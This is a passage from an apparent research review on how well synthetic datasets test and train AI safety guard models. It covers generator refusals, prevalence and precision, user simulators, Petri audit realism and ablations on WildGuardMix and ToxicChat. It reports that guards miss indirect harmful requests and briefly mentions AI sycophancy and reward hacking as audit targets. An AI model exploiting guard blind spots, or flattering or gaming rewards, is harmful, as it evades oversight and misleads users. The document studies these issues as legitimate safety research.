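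In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests from three test sets, varying how openly each version stated the harm. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. All four text guards tested, including WildGuard, flagged more of the blunt versions than of the indirect ones. A test set full of blunt requests would therefore overstate the guards' recall if real harmful requests are often indirect.

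It is less clear how often real requests are indirect. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that harm may appear implicitly in ToxicChat's real conversations, but gives no figure for how often it does. Karne's indirect versions were mostly synthetic, so they show how guards respond to a change of wording, but not how common that wording is in real requests.

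### Requests the generator refuses to write

A generator with safety training may refuse to write some requests, and these refusals can remove far more of some kinds of request than others. If a builder asks for 100 severe and 100 mild examples, and the generator refuses 90% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones, only 10 of the 100 remaining examples will be severe, instead of half.

Some dataset builders plan for the effects of a model's guardrails. *Responsible AI in NLP* (2024) describes a dataset of biased statements and used a Mistral model partly because it lacked guardrails "that could skew statement generation". For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a dataset for rewriting toxic text politely, the team trained a separate classifier to find and remove refusals. Removing refusals does not replace the examples the model refused to write.

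A model asked for harmful text may also write a milder version of it. *PersonaHate* (2026) used eight generators to produce hateful text about 34 identity groups, and only 13.9% of the 791,283 outputs counted as hateful. These outputs were statements rather than requests to a chatbot. Human writers can leave gaps too, and those who wrote the Kazakh prompts were allowed to avoid categories they found distressing.

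The requests that a generator refuses to write are often blatant ones that a guard would easily detect, so losing them could make a test harder. Instructing the generator to write obviously harmful requests could make the test easier. The net effect has to be measured.

Some evidence suggests that model-written wording does not have a large effect by itself. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used models without safety training to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on these found no significant difference between the originals and the rewrites. However, each rewrite kept the content of a human-written post, so the comparison could not detect kinds of content that generated requests lack. It also excluded the 16 posts that the tool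 no longer flagged after rewriting.

### Frequency apart from wording

Even if Q contains every kind of request, worded as users would word it, it can still have the wrong proportions. The loss of precision already seen when 6% or 1% of requests are harmful becomes more severe at one in a thousand. A guard with 90% recall that also flags 5% of harmless requests would have these results on 10,000 requests:

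| Harmful share | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 7.1% | 639 of 710 | 465 of 9,290 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 500 of 9,990 | 1.8% |

The distributions in the first and last rows are 0.499 apart, five times the distance in the example with the missing kinds. The correction is still simple because Q is above zero everywhere. It requires the guard's recall and false alarm rate, which is a good reason to publish those separately instead of a single F1 score.

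The false alarm rate is also easier to measure on real data than recall, because most real requests are harmless and measuring recall requires many harmful ones. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. At that rate, a guard with 90% recall would have a precision of about 8% if one request in a thousand were harmful. That is still low, but more than four times the figure in the last row.

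### What a small random sample can show

A modest random sample of real requests is enough to estimate an overall error rate. For an error rate p and a sample of n independent requests, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 944 requests and an error rate of 20%, it is 1.3 percentage points. The total amount of traffic has almost no effect on the standard error.

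In the earlier example, a random sample of 944 requests would estimate the true error of 8.5% to within about 0.9 points, which is close enough to show that the measured 5% was too low. About 94 of those requests would be of kinds the generator never writes, and reading the guard's mistakes might reveal what those kinds are.

A rare kind of request that makes up one in a thousand has a 39% chance (0.999^944) of being absent from a random sample of 944. About 3,000 requests are needed for a 95% chance of including even one, and one example is almost no evidence of how often the guard fails on that kind. Collecting about a hundred examples would take 100,000 requests. If harmful requests as a whole were that rare, a sample of 944 would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate but no useful estimate of recall.

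Builders therefore look for harmful requests instead of waiting for them to turn up. But OpenAI's moderation tool selected the harmful in-the-wild prompts in WildGuardMix, so a real request that the tool misses has zero probability of being included, just like a request that the generator can't produce. As a test, the selected prompts would not be as accurate as a random sample.

Suppose half of harmful requests are open and half are indirect, and the selection tool finds 90% of the open ones and 20% of the indirect ones. Open requests will then make up 82% of the selected sample. A guard that catches 95% of open requests and 50% of indirect ones will have a recall of 87% on this sample, but only 72.5% on all harmful requests. A larger sample would make the 87% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

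A builder can balance a dataset without distorting it by sampling at random within the harmful and harmless groups and restoring the real proportions afterwards. This requires correct labels for the whole pool, or at least for a random part of it. Automatic tools are a poor substitute for correct labels, since OpenAI's tool and Detoxify had limited overlap in what they flagged on WildChat.

Other filters can remove whole kinds of request. The open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind* came from WildChat, but Jiang and colleagues kept only English, non-toxic requests of 15 to 200 characters, and had ambiguous ones revised for clarity. These filters suited their purpose, but a test set built this way would contain few of the harmful requests a guard is meant to catch, and no long or confusing ones.

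The formula also assumes that requests are independent. WildChat contains many copies of the same jailbreaks, so a sample of its messages holds less information than the same number of independent requests would.

### When training data need not match real requests

Training data, unlike test data, do not have to resemble P. A guard needs to learn the decision boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and examples close to either side of that boundary help it more than thousands of ordinary requests. If a guard learned the boundary perfectly, it would make no errors on any mixture of requests, however unrealistic its training data.

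This is the idea behind the harmless look-alikes in WildGuardMix. *BingoGuard* (2025), which describes another guard model, collected words such as "kill" and "eliminate" from harmful prompts and had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing them.

The argument holds if three things are true. First, requests must have the same correct labels in training and in use. Second, the guard must be able to learn the real rule, and there must be no easier rule that happens to give the same labels on the training data. For example, if all the harmful prompts came from GPT-4 and all the harmless ones from real users, a guard could get a perfect training score by recognising GPT-4's style. Third, the examples must cover the boundary wherever real requests come near it. Where Q is zero, the guard has to extrapolate from other kinds of request, and whether it does so correctly depends on luck or on what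 the underlying model has already learned.

In Karne's experiments, Qwen3Guard initially caught 24% of the harmful requests that the protected chatbot would have answered. Training on the original requests alone raised this to 42%. Adding open and indirect versions of each request raised it to 98%, but the guard then flagged more harmless text. Including matched versions of harmless requests as well reduced these false alarms, with detection at 89%. The rewritten requests improved detection even though they were not designed to reproduce the proportions of real traffic.

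When Karne instead added harmless prompts that looked dangerous, from an existing test for excessive refusals, the improvement on other test sets disappeared. The guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless. The added prompts were all correctly labelled and close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, but there were no similar harmful prompts to balance them.

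## Comparisons of generated and real user messages

Researchers can look for these differences by asking people and language models to make the same request and comparing what they write. Most such studies concern user simulators, language models that play the user so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Like a model that generates prompts for a safety dataset, a simulator has to write messages that a person might have typed.

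### People and models as customers

Two studies from 2026 used tau-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent can look up and change orders in a database, and the customer has written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. A language model normally plays the customer, but both studies used people instead and kept the agent the same.

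*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with participants recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each participant worked on four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. Simulated and human messages were similar in length. Simulated users averaged 13.4 words per message, and the human groups averaged between 11.2 and 14.8. Tone differed more. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated user turns and 19.9% of human ones, and questions appeared in 18.8% of simulated turns and 9.8% of human ones.

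Generated and real messages can be similar on average but differ in spread. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups of people each covered every task. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also tended to give all their information at once. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person would ask for help with a return and give a first name. People were also more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake.

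These habits make the agent's tasks easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more than that with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect 22 failures in a hundred conversations instead of 36. That simulator is the extreme case out of 31, and the average gap in the other study was smaller. There, the agent succeeded in 50% of simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with American participants.

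The smaller average gap combines larger gaps in opposite directions, which partly cancel out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Some of the difference on the failed tasks could be due to chance, since each difficulty level had only three tasks, and an agent that completes a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row.

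Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users to see who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. People misread their instructions or followed only part of them more often than simulators did, so a developer who fixed the failures found in simulation would be addressing a different set of failures from those that occur with real customers.

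The simulators also approximated some groups of users better than others, which a single success rate from simulated users would not show. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, simulated success rates were off by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

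### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

The participants in those studies were acting out instructions, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people who had their own reasons for writing. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had a language model summarise each user's goal. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in new conversations with a chatbot.

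Another model described how the user behaved in every conversation: how they made requests, reacted to answers and gave background, what tone they took, and what each message did in the exchange. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, and M(c) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

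½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c))

The divergence is 0 when the two sets are spread across the clusters in the same way. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest of the ordinary models, had a divergence of 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing.

A simple classifier using only the embedded descriptions distinguished real users from any one simulator with at least 90.9% accuracy. By the same reasoning as for Suh and Chang's classifier, the total variation distance between the two sets of descriptions was at least 0.82, ignoring sampling error.

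Mehri and colleagues compared real coding users with users simulated by Gemini, looking at which kinds of behaviour fell into clusters dominated by one group or the other. The simulator reproduced requests for alternatives, rejections of proposed solutions and corrections of errors. It seldom produced the terse, bossy, purely transactional messages that real users send, and it added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells that real users mostly leave out. The missing messages are the more serious problem for a safety dataset, because reweighting can correct only for the surplus pleasantries.

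Part of the measured gap may come from differences between the chatbots. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model from 2026. People could well be curter with an assistant that repeatedly gets their code wrong. The descriptions also came from a language model, although 15 people asked to pick the odd one out of three agreed with the clusters 86.7% of the time.

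When the researchers compared the users' messages directly, without the descriptions, the gaps were small. They attributed this to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because every simulator had received its goal from a real conversation. Someone who builds a safety dataset from a list of harms doesn't have goals from real conversations, so the requests can be unrealistic in subject as well as manner.

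Many of the simulators also behaved much like one another. When Gemini and GPT-5.4 each wrote half the conversations, the divergence for coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, but pairing models that already behaved alike brought no improvement. Mixing generators helps if they differ, though the gain here was small compared with the remaining divergence.

### Telling a model to write like a person

Describing the missing behaviour in a simulator's instructions can improve the match with some groups of real users and worsen it with others. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated users to be polite at most once or twice per conversation. The simulated success rates then moved closer to the human ones for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from them for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator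 an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. In a trial on 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to human ones. But its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, where 100 is a perfect match. The trial was small, and a better persona may exist. Still, an instruction aimed at one trait also changes others, and someone without human conversations for comparison would see only that the model had become less polite, as requested.

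Rao and colleagues' instruction to GPT-4, that requests should be realistic for a user, is much vaguer than any of these and probably had little effect on the wording.

### A model trained on the user's side

Naous, Laban and colleagues used training instead of instructions to make a model imitate users. Developers ordinarily train a chat model to predict the assistant's replies in conversations, but Naous and colleagues trained their model, UserLM, to predict the user's messages. UserLM rarely answered its own question when the assistant asked it to.

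They began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, leaving 384,336. They split these by user, so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The model had to write the first message from the summary alone, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far. After the last answer, it had to produce a marker meaning that the user had left.

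The summary made it possible to steer the model towards a task, but a complete summary would have led the model to simply repeat it. A conversation with three user messages gave four training examples, one for each message and one for the user's departure. The full training set had just over a million examples, and the researchers used it to train two base models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

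To test the result on other people's messages, they used PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. Perplexity (lower is better) was 7.42 for the larger UserLM and 36.29 for a chat model of the same size, when both had the summary. The researchers also compared the messages that the models wrote with those that people had written:

| Test | GPT-4o told to act as a user | UserLM, 8 billion parameters | People in PRISM |
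|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the words of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Leaving when the real user left (F1) | 0.01 | 0.64 | |
| Keeping to the question when the assistant suggests another topic | 71% | 95% | |

GPT-4o did this badly even though its instructions told it to spread information over several messages, avoid wordiness and make occasional typos. The overlap row is relevant to safety data too, because a generator that receives the definition of a harm and repeats its vocabulary will write requests that match the definition better than real requests do.

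The detector's result is weaker evidence than it seems. Naous and colleagues point out that such tools mostly learn to recognise the style of assistants. A message can lack that style without resembling anything a user would write.

They then used the simulators to present 65 mathematics and programming problems to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per problem. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of it played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM repeated itself, left things out and often added requirements, such as a particular name for a function. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as the more realistic estimate, but UserLM may have made the tasks harder by being confused rather than lifelike. The experiment included no human users, so it cannot show which score is closer to what they would have experienced.

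The customer-service comparison suggests that a simulator's confusion can explain much of an agent's lower success rate. Zhou and colleagues included UserLM among their 31 simulators, and it scored 62.0 on their index, against 71.2 for GPT-4o. It averaged 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM's trouble following complicated instructions.

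In the WildChat comparison, UserLM had the smallest divergence of all 24 simulators for writing (0.411) and was in the upper third for coding. Mehri and colleagues warn that UserLM's training data overlap with their test conversations. Training on WildChat produced a model that imitates WildChat's users well but does not generalize to other kinds of people, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be too small to play a customer with a page of instructions.

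Checking a simulator also requires real messages. Wu and Khatua trained two models in the same way to imitate replies to Reddit posts, one on 10,000 generated replies and the other on about 10,000 human ones. The reward, which measured similarity to the target reply, rose steadily with the generated replies but barely changed with the human ones. The results from generated replies alone would have suggested that the method was working.

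### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

A generator for a safety dataset often has to write only the opening message, which is a simpler task than UserLM's. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a 2026 post by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests how well models can write such messages and whether using them makes tests of chatbots more realistic.

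The researchers took the first messages of WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a brief description of each. They trained two base models to turn descriptions back into messages, one on 200,000 description-message pairs and the other on 20,000. A third base model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, got no extra training and was instead given many pairs in its instructions. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.5 a real WildChat message next to a generated one with the same description and asked it to pick the real one.

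All three base models fooled the judge far more often than Haiku did, even when Haiku was also given many examples. This fits the evidence that training a model as an assistant makes it worse at playing the user. The base models' advantage shrank outside WildChat. When the descriptions came from 45 of the first author's own requests to a coding agent, every generator wrote less convincing messages.

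Next the researchers added the Llama model to Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri one language model, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the user and tries to bring out bad behaviour in the model being tested. The auditor could describe the message it needed, receive several versions from Llama and send one of them. The researchers ran ten audits for each of five situations designed to reveal sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

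Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results against 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an odd or vulnerable situation. The audit's first message beat the real one in 23% of comparisons without the tool and 47% with it, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. The tool did not improve results for complete audits.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. The researchers looked for three giveaways in it: unnatural behaviour by the user, a story that unfolds too neatly, and content that looks like a test of harmful behaviour. With the tool, unnatural behaviour came up in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but the other two remained common. Even with better sentences, the auditor was still following a plan that required the user to raise a worrying subject and escalate in an orderly way. A person in a crisis might wander off the subject, paste in something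 irrelevant or stop replying.

When the judge mistook a real WildChat conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely the neat story or the user's behaviour. A neat story is therefore a reliable sign of a test, but the judge's reliance on harmful subjects is partly bias. Filtering a safety dataset for realism with such a judge would probably remove realistic prompts because their subject is harmful.

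The figures can also depend on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, had the same kind of judge compare ten generated transcripts with ten from WildChat in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever came second, and the generated transcripts won 30 to 43 percentage points more often in that position. For Opus 4.5 the difference was 7 to 9 points. If the bias affected audits with and without the tool equally, the rise from 23% to 47% would still reflect a real improvement in the first messages, but it is less certain that the judge could hardly tell them from real ones.

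Real material can make the situations in generated data more realistic, as well as the wording. Anthropic reports giving Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a chatbot, to copy or adapt. This led the judge to rate audits for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, as more realistic. Menon used a similar method for different situations, but Opus 4.5 picked out the generated transcript in all 50 comparisons of a pilot run.

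Real messages can make a generated request sound natural if its subject is already known. In the generator experiment, the subjects came from descriptions of real messages. If a builder wrote the descriptions from a list of harms instead, the generator would produce natural-sounding requests for whatever was on the list, including requests that nobody makes.

### What people ask about security and privacy

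*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what real users ask about a sensitive subject by searching a release of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable material from the English part left 1.7 million prompts. Three language models, voting by majority, identified 14,727 of these as being about digital security or privacy. On 500 prompts labelled by two researchers, this method had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.86.

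The researchers sorted the prompts into nine subject categories, drew 50 at random from each and read all 450 to see what the users wanted:

| Purpose | Share of the 450 prompts |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33.3% |
| User-side navigation | 20.9% |
| Producing security or privacy material | 13.8% |
| Defensive action | 11.8% |
| Questions about the chatbot itself | 10.2% |
| Harmful or offensive requests | 6.9% |

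The most common request is a plain question, such as "What is covert channel?" Some are exam questions. Requests for defensive action ask how to assess or counter a threat, which presumably often requires attack vocabulary. Users who ask about the chatbot itself are probing its security and privacy, a purpose that is easy to overlook when listing harms.

The 6.9%, or 31 prompts, includes requests for help with attacks and exploits. One asks how to get past a Windows login, which someone locked out of their own laptop might also ask. This share is a poor guide to how common such requests are, because Kim and colleagues took equal numbers of prompts from common and rare categories. They also excluded conversations flagged as toxic, prompts that began with known jailbreak phrases, and prompts of more than 7,000 characters, many of which were jailbreaks. These choices were reasonable for a study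 of ordinary questions, but they removed many of the requests that a guard model is meant to catch.

In a check of whether real requests make sense on their own, 100 conversations contained 171 security and privacy prompts, only 10 of which depended on earlier messages. This suggests that users don't usually spread a sensitive request over several messages. But the classifier used to identify these prompts was instructed to exclude those too vague to interpret, as well as technical questions with no explicit security concern. It would therefore have excluded a message like "what can i do", sent after a long description of a daughter's phone.

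The contrast with standard safety tests is still considerable. Golchin and Wetter criticised those tests for repetition and openly alarming words, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) gives separate evidence of the repetition. It combined AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, then removed near-duplicates and a handful of out-of-scope items. Of the 520 AdvBench prompts, all written by a language model without safety training, 360 remained, as did all 200 HarmBench prompts, which people wrote. The comparison is rough because some prompts may have been removed for duplicating prompts in another test.

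None of the three tests covered privacy or suicide and self-harm as a published list of hazards defines them, so the researchers who combined the tests had to write 30 more prompts by hand. Real users raise both subjects, with privacy questions appearing in WildChat and conversations about self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### From customers to harmful requests

Most of the evidence about wording comes from people returning keyboards, booking flights or asking for code. Participants in the customer-service studies were paid to pose as customers and follow instructions. They had not lost any money or luggage, so their messages are closer to annotator-written prompts than to in-the-wild ones. Real customers might be ruder and more confused than these participants, in which case the studies understate the gap between generated and real messages.

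Several of the differences, such as when users leave a conversation or whether they accept a change of subject, cannot appear in a single request. Politeness can appear in one, but a guard model should be able to ignore the word "please". The amount of detail is more likely to matter, because a generated request that spells out the method and the purpose is easier to label as harmful than a real one that says only "get into wifes phone". Karne's results suggest that testing on blunt requests overstates recall, and testing on detailed generated requests could do the same.

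Missing detail can also cause false alarms. Someone who types "how to kill it without anyone noticing" may mean a background program on a shared computer. A generator asked for a harmless prompt would probably mention the program, because the dataset builder wants the label to be clear.

People with harmful aims may not write like customers, however. Some paste in a jailbreak they found online, as many WildChat users did, and a dataset can copy that text exactly. Others may choose their words more carefully than customers do. Model-written wording also made no significant difference in the forum-post comparison from *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. If that held for requests, wording would matter less than which requests are in the dataset and which details they contain.

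None of these studies tested a guard model on both real harmful requests and generated requests for the same things. Such a test would need about 300 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 80% to 70%, and fewer if each generated request were paired with a real one. WildGuardMix has more than enough harmful in-the-wild prompts for this, but the moderation tool that selected them probably missed many of the terse and indirect requests on which a guard is most likely to fail.

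## Training experiments with synthetic data and small real samples

Training experiments can show whether the differences between generated and real requests matter to a classifier. Researchers train the same model on different data, test each version on real requests and compare the errors. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind, and the real requests they collected for it are still used to test guard models.

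ToxicChat uses a random sample of the first messages that visitors sent to the Vicuna demo site between 30 March and 12 April 2023. After the removal of noise, personal details and the few non-English messages, 10,166 prompts remained, of which 7.1% were toxic. Four researchers labelled the prompts, but first used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, to pick out those that were very probably harmless. They accepted these as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this shortcut missed one in 48 toxic prompts.

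The team scored classifiers only on prompts that people had read, so about 13% of the prompts are harmful in the version of the test that Rao and colleagues used, compared with 7.1% in the whole dataset. Others use the full test half, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis did when it scored guards on 5,083 ToxicChat prompts for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. ToxicChat scores for the same guard can therefore differ by several points between studies. For example, a guard with a precision and recall of 70.8% on the 2,853 prompts that people read would have an F1 score of 70.8 out of 100 on that smaller test. If it also flagged 2% of the other 2,230 prompts, its score on the full test would be 66.6.

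### Classifiers trained on other kinds of text

Lin and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on half of ToxicChat and tested it on the other half. They also trained copies of it on six older toxicity datasets. These are averages over five runs, with two of the weaker datasets left out:

| Training data | Kind of text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
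| ToxiGen | Model-written statements about minority groups | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Snippets of web text | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | Messages to earlier chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All six older datasets | Mixed | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | Requests to Vicuna | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

A classifier trained on ToxiGen, which is machine-generated, scored an F1 of 30.5, compared with 72.1 for one trained on ToxicChat. This gap may be weaker evidence against synthetic data than it looks, because most of it came from false alarms. The ToxiGen classifier caught 61% of the toxic prompts, not far below the ToxicChat classifier's 69%. If the test had the proportions that Rao and colleagues list, the ToxiGen classifier flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts, and the ToxicChat classifier about 3%.

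That is unsurprising for a model trained only on statements about minority groups and then tested on requests for code or travel advice. ToxiGen differs from ToxicChat in subject and form as well as in origin, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of using text written by a language model. The human-written Jigsaw comments gave no better a score than ToxiGen. ConvAbuse came closest to ToxicChat, though its F1 varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 8.0). Resemblance to chatbot requests seems to have mattered more than human authorship.

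The ToxicChat classifier also had advantages unrelated to realism in general. Its training and test prompts came from the same website and the same two weeks, and the same four people decided what counted as toxic in both sets.

### Removing the real prompts from WildGuardMix

A fairer experiment keeps most of the training data fixed. Rao and colleagues removed one source of prompts at a time from WildGuardMix, trained WildGuard again and compared the results, a procedure that researchers call an ablation. The F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts were as follows:

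| Training data | Items from the missing source | ToxicChat | Average of five public tests | WildGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 70.8 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Without in-the-wild prompts | 1,888 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| Without annotator-written prompts | 9,491 | 71.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Without synthetic vanilla prompts | 31,523 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 40,356 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

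Removing the in-the-wild prompts, about 2% of the items, lowered the ToxicChat score by 10.3 points. No other removal lowered that score. The average over the five public tests fell by only 2.2 points, and ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of that drop, since 10.3 ÷ 5 is about 2.1. Scores fell slightly on two of the other four tests and rose on two.

An average can hide a loss like this. Artificial Analysis ranks guards by their mean F1 on three tests, of which only ToxicChat consists of real traffic. If a guard's F1 fell 10.3 points on ToxicChat and stayed the same on the other two tests, its mean would fall 3.4 points.

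Removing the real examples lowered the score on WildGuard's own test by 0.2 points. That test's prompts have the same synthetic origin as most of the training data, so it estimates Σ Q(x) ℓ(x), the error on generated requests. The removal probably raised the error on prompts with the wording and subjects of real users, but Q(x) is close to zero for most such prompts, so the extra errors add little to the sum. Where Q(x) is large, tens of thousands of synthetic examples remained to keep the error low.

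A developer who had only WildGuard's own test would conclude that the in-the-wild prompts were useless, and might also make the mistake of discarding the synthetic vanilla prompts. When Rao and colleagues removed the vanilla prompts, the score on that test rose by 0.9 points, but F1 on HarmBench, which consists of blunt harmful requests, fell from 98.9 to 79.3.

Yet removing those same prompts raised the ToxicChat score by 4.5 points. The generated requests may have trained the guard to associate harm with openly stated intentions, which helps on HarmBench and hurts on requests from the Vicuna site. Or the score may have risen because the in-the-wild prompts made up a larger share of the remaining data (3.4% instead of 2.2%). The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

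### Other explanations for the ten-point drop

Rao and colleagues report one score for each version of the guard, with no repeated runs or error bars, but their comparison of base models gives a rough idea of the noise. Six different base models trained on the full dataset scored between 70.8 and 73.8 on ToxicChat and between 88.2 and 89.5 on WildGuard's own test. A drop of 10.3 points is more than three times the ToxicChat range, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The changes of 0.2 and 0.9 points on WildGuard's own test are smaller than the 1.3-point range there and could easily be noise.

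More seriously, the real training prompts and the real test prompts may have come from the same website. Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the two sources of WildGuardMix's in-the-wild prompts, partly on the Vicuna demonstration site, which is also the source of ToxicChat. Their collection began in April 2023, and ToxicChat's sample runs to 12 April, so the two may overlap by up to 12 days. The same visitors, or even the same messages, could appear in both. Rao and colleagues describe no check for this and do not say how many of the 1,888 prompts came from each collection. Some of the 10.3 points may therefore come from training on prompts from the same website as the test, a benefit that would not carry over to users of another product.

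The labels may also be unreliable, because they came from OpenAI's moderation tool. When Lin and colleagues tested that tool on ToxicChat in 2023, 84.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. Suppose it was as accurate on the prompts available for WildGuardMix, that 7.1% of those were harmful, and that the harmless examples were drawn at random from the prompts the tool didn't flag. Then about 150 of the 944 "harmful" prompts would be harmless and about 60 of the 944 "harmless" ones would be harmful, so more than a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

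Better labels were available for the in-the-wild prompts. Rao and colleagues labeled the annotator-written prompts with GPT-4, which agreed with the majority of their human annotators on prompt harm for 92% of 500 audited items. GPT-4 also scored 68.3 on ToxicChat, compared with 25.4 for OpenAI's moderation tool. The in-the-wild prompts helped despite their poor labels, and might have helped more with good ones.

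The real prompts may also have taught the guard to treat sexual requests as harmful, rather than teaching it how users write. Most of what OpenAI's tool flagged on WildChat was sexual, so sexual requests probably dominate the 944 harmful examples. If many of ToxicChat's toxic prompts are sexual too, learning this could explain most of the guard's gain. A generator could supply sexual requests once a builder knew they were needed. Rao and colleagues could have tested this explanation by removing the harmful and harmless real prompts separately, or by comparing precision and recall, but they published only F1 scores.

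The guard did no worse on ToxicChat without the annotator-written prompts, even though there are five times as many of them. As in the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, text written by people was no substitute for requests to a chatbot.

### Exchanging one dataset for another

A newer experiment confirms how closely a guard's scores follow its training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-GUARD, which adds small trained components to a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on each of three datasets and averaged the F1 scores over three runs:

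| Training data | AEGIS2.0 test | WildGuard's test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.00 | 82.91 | 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 | 88.87 | 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 79.36 | 73.80 | 83.69 |

Each version scored best on the test that matched its training data. Switching the training data from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat raised the ToxicChat score by 14 points and lowered the score on WildGuard's test by 15. ToxicChat's training half has only about 5,000 prompts. WildGuardMix has over 80,000 more items, but the extra data did not make up for the mismatch.

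The guard may have scored lower on WildGuard's test because a fortnight of messages to one website probably contains few requests about some of the harms on Rao and colleagues' list, and a guard trained on none of these requests may miss them. But WildGuard's test is synthetic, so some of the errors could be on prompts that no user would type. The experiment also changes both the definition of harm and the source of the prompts. It does not mix the datasets in different proportions, so it gives no estimate of how many real prompts would close the gap.

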